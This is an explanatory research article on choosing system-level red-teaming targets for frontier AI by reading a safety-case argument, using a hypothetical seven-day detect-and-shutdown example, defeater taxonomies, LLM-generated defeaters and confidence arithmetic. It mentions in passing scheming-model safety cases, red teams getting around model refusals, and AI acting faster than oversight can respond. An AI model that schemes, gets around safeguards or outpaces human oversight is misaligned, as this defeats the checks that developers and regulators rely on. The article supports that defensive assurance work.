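# Using the structure of an assurance argument to target system-level red-teaming

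## Assurance arguments and the two ways of challenging them

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence used to justify a conclusion about a system. When the conclusion is that the system is safe enough for a stated use, the argument, with its evidence and context, makes up a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. These industries used to assure safety by following fixed design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not encourage developers to assess safety comprehensively. Interest in safety cases has since spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that they now feature in leading developers' safety policies and international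 research agendas.

A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides, for instance a board or a regulator. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although practitioners mostly believe they are. Critics have complained that a case can give a false sense of assurance. An argument that a release decision depends on therefore needs a serious challenge first. Challengers can examine the document or attack the system it describes.

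### The parts of an argument

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. The top claim is usually broad, for example that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, and nobody can check it directly. The developer therefore keeps breaking it into smaller sub-claims until each is specific enough to assess with evidence. Evidence can be a test result, a written procedure, a case study or an expert's opinion.

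*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for making assurance arguments more rigorous, separates two kinds of step. An evidential step runs from a piece of evidence to the claim directly above it. A reasoning step runs from several sub-claims to their parent claim, and it often needs an additional statement, called a side-claim, to be valid. For example, a developer might argue that a test campaign was sound because the procedure was sound, the means of judging the results was sound, and the testers ran the right software. The conclusion follows only with the side-claim that nothing else could have spoiled the campaign. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning steps to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the parent claim. Developers achieve this by writing out the side-claims, which also gives critics specific statements to challenge.

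An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without evidence. Some assumptions appear in the document as side-claims, and others are unstated. An assumption is load-bearing if its being false would leave the top claim unsupported.

Two notations for drawing assurance arguments are common, and both date from the 1990s. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name, and each "argument" explains how the items below it support the claim above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws a similar tree from six elements (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications). Its goals correspond to CAE's claims.

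A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. It can count against a claim directly, against the quality of the evidence, or against the inference from the evidence to the claim. Anyone may raise a defeater, but raising it doesn't establish whether the doubt is right. A defeater is sustained if the doubt is investigated and found to be right, and refuted if it is found to be wrong.

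### The running example: seven days to shut down

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument, in which a developer could argue that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Evaluators can test the model on hacking tasks that represent conventional attacks, but they cannot write tests for forms of attack that nobody has foreseen. For novel attacks, the argument therefore relies on evidence that, after release, the developer will have adequate monitoring for new attacks, a protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring finds one, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

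*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands this branch and adds deadlines to it. The details are hypothetical, and the paper does not present the result as a strong argument. But the argument is short enough to keep in mind all at once, and it has real weaknesses.

| Part | Wording | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | The developer detects a new type of AI-enabled attack and takes the AI system offline within 7 days. | |
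| Detection claim | Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within 1 day. | **D1:** In the past, novel attacks that did not use AI have gone undetected for many weeks. |
| Revision claim | The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detecting a novel attack. | |
| Shutdown claim | The developer takes the AI system offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. | **D2:** There is evidence of decision makers under pressure to keep the system online, and of people not following the shutdown protocol as a result. |
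| Side-claim | The three activities follow one another without delay. | |

The seven days matter because the claim in a neighbouring branch of the same argument is that a novel AI-enabled attack will not do more than $1 billion of harm in that time. The three deadlines add up to exactly seven days, so if one stage runs a day late and no other finishes early, the parent claim is false. The side-claim covers a less obvious failure, in which every stage meets its deadline but the case waits in someone's inbox between stages.

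D1 challenges the evidence for the detection claim. Barrett and colleagues think it quite likely to be sustained, because attackers work to avoid detection and some vulnerabilities have gone unnoticed while attackers exploited them. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency protocol, which counts only if the test represented real conditions. D2 challenges that side-claim. The test may not represent real conditions if shutting down has no serious consequences in a drill but would in an actual emergency. D2 doesn't specify the source of the pressure, but the original template has a matching defeater, that developers face strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market, so commercial pressure is the natural reading.

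Under the rules that Barrett and colleagues follow, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, so two doubts near the bottom are enough to suspend the whole conclusion. The team then has to decide in what order to investigate the doubts and find out whether they are right. To help with the ordering, the paper also attaches illustrative probabilities to each part of the argument.

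### Reading the argument and attacking the system

Argument review is adversarial examination of the written argument. Barrett and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a team building a safety case for its own system is reasoning towards a conclusion it wants, so someone else should look for the flaws. They propose that the team challenge the case first, followed by people elsewhere in the company and then outsiders, with repairs to the case after each round.

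*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the outside stage in practice. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, with little contact with the company. They checked each element of the argument for logical validity, traced ways the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the cited evidence. They produced a list of defeaters attached to points in the argument, and counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the top claim, or a part it depends on, is false or unjustified.

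A reviewer can find significant flaws in an assurance argument by reading it, without access to the system. In the running example, the $1 billion limit rests on the historical claim that no past novel attack caused losses above that figure in the seven days after its *detection*. But the seven days allowed for shutdown include the day allowed for detecting the attack. The historical claim doesn't cover losses before detection, and if D1 is right, those losses may have weeks to build up.

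System red-teaming is adversarial testing of a deployed model together with its tools, safeguards, staff and procedures. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), describes red-teaming more loosely, as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Much of what is called red-teaming tests only the model. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, distinguishes between the model, the product built on it, and the system, which is the product together with its users and environment. It argues that most safety efforts neglect the context of deployment. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws a similar line between "micro-level" testing of the model and "macro-level" testing, though its macro level is broader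 and covers a system from the first idea to its retirement.

The difference matters a lot for the seven-day claim, which is about the people and tools that watch for attacks, the people who rewrite the safety case, and the executives who can order a shutdown, and hardly at all about the model. A system-level red team could stage an unfamiliar kind of attack, time the response, and report what it observed, including whether and when the alert arrived.

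People use "red-teaming" for both activities, which can be confusing. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers", meaning people who review the argument. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it plans to red-team sketches of safety cases, and also discusses red teams that try to break safety measures. The wider sense has a precedent, since red-teaming began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and later became a technical procedure, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026).

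Neither activity can replace the other. For the detection claim, a reviewer can point to D1 and correctly conclude that nothing in the case supports detection within a day. This does not show that detection takes longer, because D1 concerns other organisations and attacks made without AI, and this developer's monitoring might be unusually good. Only observations of the monitoring at work can settle the question, and the reviewer has none.

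Red-teaming has the opposite weakness. A red team can break something that no claim depends on, so a list of successful attacks does not show which of them bear on the decision to deploy. For example, the claim in the template's branch on conventional attacks is that the AI system would not make attackers more capable "even absent safeguards". A red team that defeats the model's refusals has found a real flaw, which the developer may well want to fix, but it has not challenged this claim, which already assumes the safeguards are gone. To challenge it, the team would have to show that the model without its refusals helps an attacker do more.

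When a red team finds nothing, the result is even harder to use without an argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources. The AI Security Institute accepts a red team's failure as evidence for a safety case, but only with an argument that the search was reliable, for example that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

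### Letting the argument choose the targets

Argument-directed testing joins the two activities. Reviewers read the assurance argument to find weakly supported statements that the conclusion depends on. Testers then attack the deployed system at those points, and the reviewers use the results to sustain or refute the defeater that prompted each test. In the running example, testers would target the speed of detection because of D1 and the behaviour of decision makers under pressure because of D2. They would not test the refusals for this argument. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers choose targets without reference to the argument, remains a separate activity.

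Using the structure of an assurance argument to target red-teaming does not appear to be an established, named method in frontier AI research. Older safety and security engineering may hold closer precedents; security testers, for example, have long worked from threat models. The closest label is "safety case with red team validation", which Google DeepMind's safety policy has listed as one level of mitigation, according to the AI Security Institute. The phrase connects safety cases with red-teaming but does not specify how a team should get from one to the other.

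The parts exist separately, and some are better developed than others. Barrett and colleagues give a procedure for deciding which defeaters to investigate first and note that settling a doubt about evidence may take new evaluation or testing, but they do not explain how to design an attack on the system for that purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table that sorts defeaters by the part of a safety case they target. One entry, unresolved and rated "High", is that an AI system may act faster than human oversight can respond. A red team could test this. But such tables are not yet routine. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar and Hunter find that engineers still handle defeaters ad hoc and describe them inconsistently, and they propose a standard record for each.

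Other work goes in the reverse direction, from attack results to arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists red-teaming among the techniques that can supply evidence for safety cases. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) puts red-team results on groups of interacting AI agents into a safety-case template with slots for hazards, claims, evidence and defeaters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) asks evaluators to report every result alongside the claim it supports. Argument-directed testing needs this too, because a result can settle a defeater only if someone can attach it to a claim. The least developed part is the middle of the procedure, where a team turns a written doubt such as D2 into a fair test of a working organisation.

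## Finding the assumptions the conclusion depends on

The seven-day argument fits in a table of five rows, but most assurance arguments are much longer. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers choosing targets for a red team have to find the few statements in such a document that, if false, would leave the conclusion unsupported. They can do this in five steps, most of which adapt older methods for criticising arguments and plans.

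### Confidence as the removal of doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, asked what justifies confidence in an assurance argument. Their answer, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that confidence in a claim grows only as people find and eliminate reasons to doubt it. A successful test adds confidence only once someone can say which doubt it removes. Later writers call this approach eliminative argumentation.

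In this method, a rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, an undermining defeater against the evidence, and an undercutting defeater against the inference. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety might be a penguin (rebutting), really a bat (undermining), or a bird too young to fly (undercutting).

The shutdown claim in the running example rests on a successful drill of the emergency protocol, and all three kinds of defeater apply to it. A rebutting defeater would be a past emergency in which executives kept a dangerous product online. An undermining defeater would be that the team drilled an out-of-date version of the protocol. D2, the doubt about pressure on decision makers, is undercutting because the drill may have gone exactly as reported and still be a poor guide to an emergency. The labels vary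 between methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for weak evidence too, but the names matter little if a reviewer looks for all three kinds.

Goodenough and colleagues track doubts in a diagram called a confidence map. Their example is a medical device whose keypad markings are supposed to be unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials showed no errors. The map lists six specific doubts about this evidence, for instance that the reviewers saw an old design or that there were too few trials. They treat four as eliminated and write their confidence as 4|6, read "four out of six", which is a count and not a probability. The two remaining doubts are that the trial users were untypical and that the trial conditions were untypical. The doubt about conditions is the same as D2, but in a different industry. Reviewers could keep raising doubts forever,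 so they stop when a statement is obvious enough that no further doubt is credible.

At least one company, BlackBerry QNX, has used the method commercially. It makes an operating system for safety-critical products, and it adopted the method for a certification in 2018 after preparing six assurance cases in other styles. The company thinks the method makes an assurance case more honest, though this is an impression rather than a measured result.

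### Step 1: Trace each path down to its evidence

The reviewer starts at the top claim and follows every line down until it ends in evidence, an assumption or nothing. GSN marks the last case with a hollow diamond under the claim the author hasn't developed yet. If the developer has published prose without a diagram, the reviewer has to draw one first. Safety engineers call this work "industrial archaeology", and Yu and colleagues warn that it can lead reviewers of long documents to check the presentation and neglect the argument.

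In the running example, one path leads from the top claim, that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, through the branch on novel attacks to the seven-day claim, and then to the shutdown claim and the drill. At each claim, the reviewer asks whether the items underneath are alternatives or are all necessary. The seven-day claim depends on all three of its sub-claims, so each one is a single point of failure rather than extra support.

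The reviewer marks the shutdown claim as singly supported because the drill is the only evidence for it. A record of executives taking a profitable product offline in a real emergency would be a second piece of evidence. The keypad claim already has two, the design review and the logs, and might still hold without one of them.

### Step 2: List what has no evidence

At each reasoning step, the reviewer asks what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If a step goes through a list of hazards or components, for example, it needs evidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that authors who can't yet close a gap should mark it with a side-claim reading "something missing here", as a reminder. A reviewer can insert the same placeholder wherever the sub-claims don't fully support the conclusion.

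In the running example, the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay goes on the list. So does the side-claim that the drill represented real conditions, because the drill's success doesn't show that it was realistic. The reviewer should also add assumptions that the developer never wrote down. One is that taking the AI system offline ends the attack, although the attackers may have saved the malicious code it wrote for them. Another is that the developer can tell when its AI system was involved in an attack.

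Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), offer a systematic way to make the list. They separate the safety argument, which gives the reasons the system is safe, from a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They think mixing the two makes both less clear and encourages authors to add unnecessary evidence.

The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which are markers the author places on links in the diagram. Each link represents an assertion, such as that the sub-claims are enough for the claim above them, or that a piece of evidence supports its claim. The author writes a short confidence argument for each marked link. For the link between the drill and the shutdown claim, this argument would have to explain why behaviour in a drill predicts behaviour in an emergency. If the author hasn't written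 one, the reviewer adds the link to the list.

### Step 3: Look for one assumption in several places

Two branches that depend on the same claim or assumption can look independent because they are drawn apart in the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an author may establish a claim in one place and use it in many others, in which case the argument is no longer a tree. Shared assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to spot. The reviewer can find them by writing down each item from step 2 once and listing every claim that depends on it.

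Two claims in the running example depend on prompt detection: the seven-day claim, because detection is the first of the three stages, and the claim about the $1 billion limit in the neighbouring branch, because its evidence leaves out losses before detection. If D1 is right, both branches fail.

The commercial pressure on the decision makers in D2 also applies to the staff who revise the safety case, because they work for the same company and know that their revision could force a shutdown. The pressure could therefore slow both stages at once, which affects the calculation of how likely the whole argument is to hold.

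### Step 4: Negate each statement

The reviewer now supposes, one at a time, that each claim, side-claim and assumption is false, and asks whether the top claim still has support. For most of the running example, the reviewer can quickly see that it does not, because the three deadlines leave no slack.

It is harder to tell whether the conclusion depends on the revision claim. Suppose the developer needs two weeks to update the safety case. The argument then fails as written, but whether the delay is dangerous depends on the emergency protocol. If staff must finish the revision before anyone can order a shutdown, a dangerous system stays online while they work. If executives can shut the system down first and revise the case afterwards, the developer can repair the argument by removing the deadline, and a red team would waste its time testing whether the developer can meet it.

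This step resembles a method for testing an organisation's plans that James Dewar set out in RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). According to one newsletter's account of the book, an assumption is load-bearing if the plan would change significantly were the assumption false. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false. Dewar looks for the two properties separately, then ranks the assumptions that have both.

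This separation helps red teams choose targets. The developer's control over its own servers is load-bearing, since without it nobody could take the system offline, but few plausible events would remove it within a week. The model's refusals are vulnerable, because users often find ways around them, but the seven-day claim doesn't depend on them. The realism of the drill is both load-bearing and vulnerable, so it is worth testing.

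Negating statements one at a time misses failures that need several things to go slightly wrong. To find these, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a counter-case, which in their framework is a complete assurance argument for the negation of the top claim. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case also wrote counter-cases. In the running example, a counter-case could start with an attack that spreads unnoticed for three days. The security team treats it as conventional, so nobody tells the people responsible for the safety case until the end of the week. Executives then ask for confirmation before they give up a day's revenue, and losses pass $1 billion in the meantime. No single step is far-fetched, and a red team could stage most of them.

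*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as a contrary approach because it argues negatively, by refuting every reason why the top claim could be false. Assurance 2.0 instead keeps a positive argument and attaches doubts, called defeaters, to it. Each defeater can grow into a small argument that confirms or refutes the doubt, and it stays in the record for later reviewers. The difference hardly matters for choosing targets, since both approaches produce doubts attached to specific places in an argument.

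### Step 5: Compare the evidence with the claim

Evidence can be genuine and carefully collected but concern something other than the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each statement in an argument as "object O satisfies property P in environment E". A reviewer can rewrite a claim and its evidence this way by hand and check whether the object, property or environment differs. In the paper's introductory example, a father has to decide whether Tim, a student, is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. Tim's licence is from one state and the game is in another, so the environments don't match.

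For the shutdown claim, the drill and the claim involve roughly the same object, which is the emergency protocol and the people who carry it out. The environment differs, as D2 suggests, because the drill had less at stake. The property may differ as well. People running a drill would naturally time it from the order to shut down, but the claim is about the time since the top-level safety claim became false, which could be days before anybody knows. A team that drilled only what happens after the order has no evidence about how long the earlier steps take.

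Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to judge how much such a mismatch matters. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the two answers are close, the evidence can't tell the cases apart. One formula for this, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, takes *c* as the claim and *e* as the evidence:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

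The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that would shut down promptly in an emergency has a 95% chance of passing an ordinary drill, and a company that would stall has a 90% chance, because a drill gives it little reason to stall. The measure is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, so passing the drill is almost worthless as evidence. If an unannounced drill that cost real revenue changed the two figures to 80% and 20%, the measure would be 0.6. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using numbers in most cases, and recommend rough judgements such as low, medium or high.

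### Using a checklist of known defeaters

Reviewers may overlook kinds of doubt that they haven't met before. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) built a checklist from published arguments. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 and found many partial assurance cases that did not mention defeaters. The search and the team's own work on small drones yielded six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team grouped them into seven categories. The examples from the paper all concern drones, and the last column gives possible counterparts in the seven-day argument.

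| Category | Subtypes | Example from the paper | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | The battery has had no fault before, so it is healthy. | No past novel attack cost over $1 billion in a week, so no future one will. |
| Contextual | 5 | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission. | Staff take the public app offline but leave business customers connected. |
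| Evidence validity | 4 | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence. | The drill did not include any cost of shutting down. |
| Requirements | 5 | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication. | Nobody has defined what makes an attack "novel". |
| Structural | 2 | An electrical short damages the transmitter, and there is no backup. | Only one executive can order a shutdown. |
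| Adversarial | 1 | Someone deliberately jams the communications. | Attackers hide their activity from the monitoring. |
| Uncertainty | 3 | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles. | An AI-enabled attack leaves traces that the developer does not collect. |

Six arguments are a small base for a taxonomy, and the paper doesn't count the defeaters, so it can't show which categories are common. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They also warn that predefined categories may limit reviewers' creativity, which is a reason to do the five steps first and consult the checklist afterwards. A further problem for red-teaming is that the category covering deliberate attackers has only one subtype, "malicious intent", and the paper refers readers to specialised lists for the details.

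### Searching with language models

Writing defeaters takes a lot of work, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) used eliminative argumentation as the framework for prompting a model. The most detailed published scores come from another 2024 experiment, in which Viger and colleagues asked GPT-4 for doubts about two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the 172 results.

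Two reviewers scored each defeater on whether it identified a flaw, located it in the argument and gave a reason. Each part could be absent, generic or specific. Depending on the reviewer and the assurance case, they rated 67% to 73% of the reasons as specific and reasonable, and 25% to 33% as generic. However, the reviewers disagreed about which reasons were specific and reasonable. On the cruise-control case they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 reasons, about as many as expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the parts and cases.

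Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate the defeaters, mostly using ones the reviewers agreed on, and tested it on 92 disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). When compared with one reviewer at a time, however, different versions of the software scored only between 0.32 and 0.76. The version the team examined most closely gave its top mark to 86 of the 92 defeaters, while each reviewer gave it to 56. This version would therefore let most of the generic defeaters through.

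Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash carry out entire reviews of assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models had to follow the four criteria in the GSN standard, which run from understanding the argument to finding its defeaters. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second. The models detected and described some real problems, but they sometimes hallucinated or wrote reviews too generic to help the developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

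Neither study measures how often the models raise false alarms or how many real flaws they miss, which are the figures a team choosing targets would most want. Viger's reviewers judged whether a doubt was specific and reasonable, and Yu and colleagues scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a doubt can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Researchers could measure both rates by planting known flaws in otherwise sound arguments. The models tested are also old, and current ones may do better.

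Murugesan and colleagues instead use software that translates the argument into logical rules and tries to prove the top claim. Someone must first enter the object, property and environment of each statement. If the proof fails, the software reports why, which helps the reviewer locate the gap, but it checks only what the argument contains. The data entry is also a weakness. A language model can suggest entries, but the team describes this help as limited.

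### Where the reading goes wrong

A reviewer can follow all five steps and still miss an assumption that nobody wrote down. The argument about Tim the driver includes no claim about the condition of his car, so a reviewer who negates every statement in it won't find faulty brakes. RAND traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making, or that were so familiar they no longer noticed them. The people who wrote the argument are therefore badly placed to find these assumptions. A counter-case helps because it starts from how harm could happen rather than from the boxes in the diagram. Reviewers can also ask the staff on the monitoring desk what usually goes wrong.

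Vague claims cause a different problem because they are hard to negate. The original template for the running example asks for "adequate" monitoring. To negate this, a reviewer has to say what inadequate monitoring would look like, and the developer can always reply that it meant something else by the word. Barrett and colleagues' version specifies detection within one day, which has a clear negation that testers can observe. Reviewers who find a vague claim should ask the developer for a number or a condition before going further.

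Doubts can be vague too. One of GPT-4's objections to the cruise-control argument was that the effectiveness of the car's radar and machine-learning system is "uncertain", with no reference to any particular claim. Gohar and Hunter cite Rushby's view that a challenge without a defined scope can't be falsified. Their standard record for defeaters therefore includes the component affected, the conditions in which the doubt applies, and the reasoning behind it.

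Long lists of trivial doubts can hide the serious ones. If the keypad team added twenty easy doubts and eliminated them all, its score would rise from 4|6 to 24|26, but the same two doubts would remain. A developer could do this deliberately, and Gohar and Hunter warn that poor documentation lets people game an audit and project false confidence. Language models make such padding easy to produce. Graydon, whom Rohlinger and colleagues cite, has observed that work on automated search tends to redefine defeaters as hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in the logic. Testers can try to cause a failure condition, but a reviewer who receives only hazards will miss faulty inferences such as the one behind the $1 billion limit.

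Step 4 is the best way to keep unimportant doubts off the list. For each doubt, the reviewer asks whether the top claim would lose its support if the doubt proved right, and sets the doubt aside if it wouldn't. For example, the reviewer would set aside a spelling mistake in the emergency protocol but keep a wrong telephone number for the executive on call.

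## Ranking the weak points by how much they matter

After working through an assurance argument, reviewers have a list of doubts, any one of which would leave the top claim unsupported if it proved right. A red team can usually test only a few of them, so the reviewers have to rank them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the paper by Barrett and colleagues that the running example comes from, gives a method for doing this with probabilities. Working through the method shows what any ranking has to take into account, although it has faults that matter for red-teaming and some safety engineers reject this use of numbers altogether.

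### Carrying confidence up the argument

Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed here as a probability. In Assurance 2.0, assessors start at the bottom of the argument and estimate how likely each claim is to be true given its evidence, and how likely the side-claim attached to that evidence is to be true. They then combine these estimates step by step up to the top claim. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two rules for combining them.

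The product rule multiplies the confidence in all the parts of a step. For a claim *C* with a side-claim *W* and sub-claims *S*₁ to *S*ₙ:

P(*C*) = P(*W*) × P(*S*₁) × … × P(*S*ₙ)

The rule assumes that the parts are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change anyone's belief in the others.

The sum-of-doubts rule works with doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. It adds the doubts about all the parts and subtracts the total from 1:

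P(*C*) ≥ 1 − [doubt(*W*) + doubt(*S*₁) + … + doubt(*S*ₙ)]

The result is a lower bound, and a negative result counts as 0. The rule doesn't require the parts to be independent, because the probability that at least one part is false can't be more than the sum of the separate probabilities, however the parts are related. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that this rule also assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list it as the most conservative rule and the one that needs no assumption about dependence.

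The running example uses these illustrative inputs:

| Part | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between the stages | | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives a confidence of 0.17 in the claim that the developer takes the system offline within seven days. The doubts about the seven inputs are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. Because this total is more than 1, the sum of doubts gives a minimum confidence of 0.

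That 0 is the lowest confidence the inputs allow, and it does not mean the claim is false. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of systems built from several components, shows that with *m* parts the minimum is 0 whenever the average confidence is 1 − 1/*m* or less. For seven parts the threshold is about 0.86, and the inputs in the running example average 0.79. The same theorem gives a maximum, which is the confidence in the weakest part, here 0.6. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, confidence in the claim could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

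The product may be more accurate here than its assumption suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and argue that multiplying the estimates for the three stages is exact. Each stage depends on the one before it, and they read the estimates as already conditional, with 0.81 as the estimate for revision if detection succeeded and 0.56 as the estimate for shutdown if both earlier stages succeeded. Their result is 0.218, which falls to 0.17 when they include the side-claim about delays. The multiplication is exact only if the people who made the estimates had those conditions in mind.

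Barrett and colleagues also asked how much confidence each input would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven inputs are equal, the sum of doubts leaves room for a doubt of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.7%, in each. Under the product rule, the confidence in each must be the seventh root of 0.95. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each input. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence that executives will obey a protocol in an emergency that hasn't happened yet, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a much larger case.

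Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If a developer notices an eighth side-claim and adds it with a confidence of 0.95, the product falls from 0.174 to 0.165, while a developer who never noticed it keeps the higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby's original method let assessors adjust the result upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and hard to reproduce.

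### Deciding what to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues put doubts about reasoning steps at the front of the queue, because they treat logical soundness as more important than any probability. Next come doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved right. Changes of that size can invalidate earlier analysis, so the team should find out early whether it needs them. The team orders the remaining doubts by a score:

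score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the doubt is right. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if the doubt proves wrong. Effort is a judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much work it would take to settle the doubt. A team can weight each quantity, and the worked example sets all the weights to 1.

According to the paper, neither D1 (slow detection) nor D2 (pressure on decision makers) challenges a reasoning step. If D1 were true, the developer could make the system less able to cause novel attacks and then collect new evidence. If D2 were true, the developer could have an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions. Barrett and colleagues judge that neither change is much harder than the other and move on to the score. A reader could disagree, because weakening the system would require repeating its evaluations, while appointing an overseer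 would not. D1 would then rank first without the score being needed.

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the doubt is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the seven-day claim if the doubt is wrong | 0.25 (up from 0.17) | 0.20 (up from 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The impact figures come from assuming that refuting D1 would raise confidence in the detection claim, given its evidence, from 0.6 to 0.85, and that refuting D2 would raise confidence in the shutdown claim, given its evidence, from 0.8 to 0.9.

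Only some of the doubts in the queue for investigation are suitable targets for a red team. Reviewers can often settle a doubt about a reasoning step without testing the system, as with the gap in the evidence for the $1 billion limit. Such doubts should stay at the front of the queue, but reviewers should handle them.

### Problems with the score

The checks in this part recalculate results from the published inputs and do not appear in Barrett and colleagues' paper. The first makes a small correction for rounding. The published impacts are differences between rounded numbers. Without rounding, they are 0.073 and 0.022, which gives scores of 1.37 and 0.84.

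Adding probability to impact is a more serious fault. In the example the probabilities are roughly ten to thirty times as large as the impacts, so impact hardly affects the order. The doubt about the spelling mistake in the emergency protocol is certainly right (probability 1), makes no difference to the top claim (impact 0) and takes almost no effort to check (say 0.1). Its score is 10, far above D1. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise teams to test how sensitive the order is to the weights. But no positive weight on impact can lower the score of such a doubt, because the probability term alone keeps it high.

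Multiplying probability by impact solves this, since the spelling mistake then scores 0. It also widens the gap between the two real doubts. D1 scores 0.75 × 0.073 / 0.6, or about 0.091, and D2 scores 0.65 × 0.022 / 0.8, or about 0.018. D1 is now about five times as urgent as D2, compared with 1.6 times under the published score.

That factor of five depends on a questionable choice. D2 challenges the drill's side-claim, but the paper's calculation leaves that side-claim at 0.7 and instead raises the confidence given the evidence. If refuting D2 raised the side-claim from 0.7 to 0.9, D2's impact would be 0.050, and D1 would be only a little more than twice as urgent. The order wouldn't change, but the size of the gap means very little. However, if the team found an easier way to investigate D2 and cut its effort from 0.8 to below about 0.49, D2 would overtake D1 on the published score.

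The definition of impact is also a problem for a red team, because it covers only how much confidence rises if a doubt proves wrong. A red team is also looking for doubts that prove right, and wants to know how much confidence would be lost if they do. D1 and D2 are equal by that second measure, because either one would remove all support from the seven-day claim.

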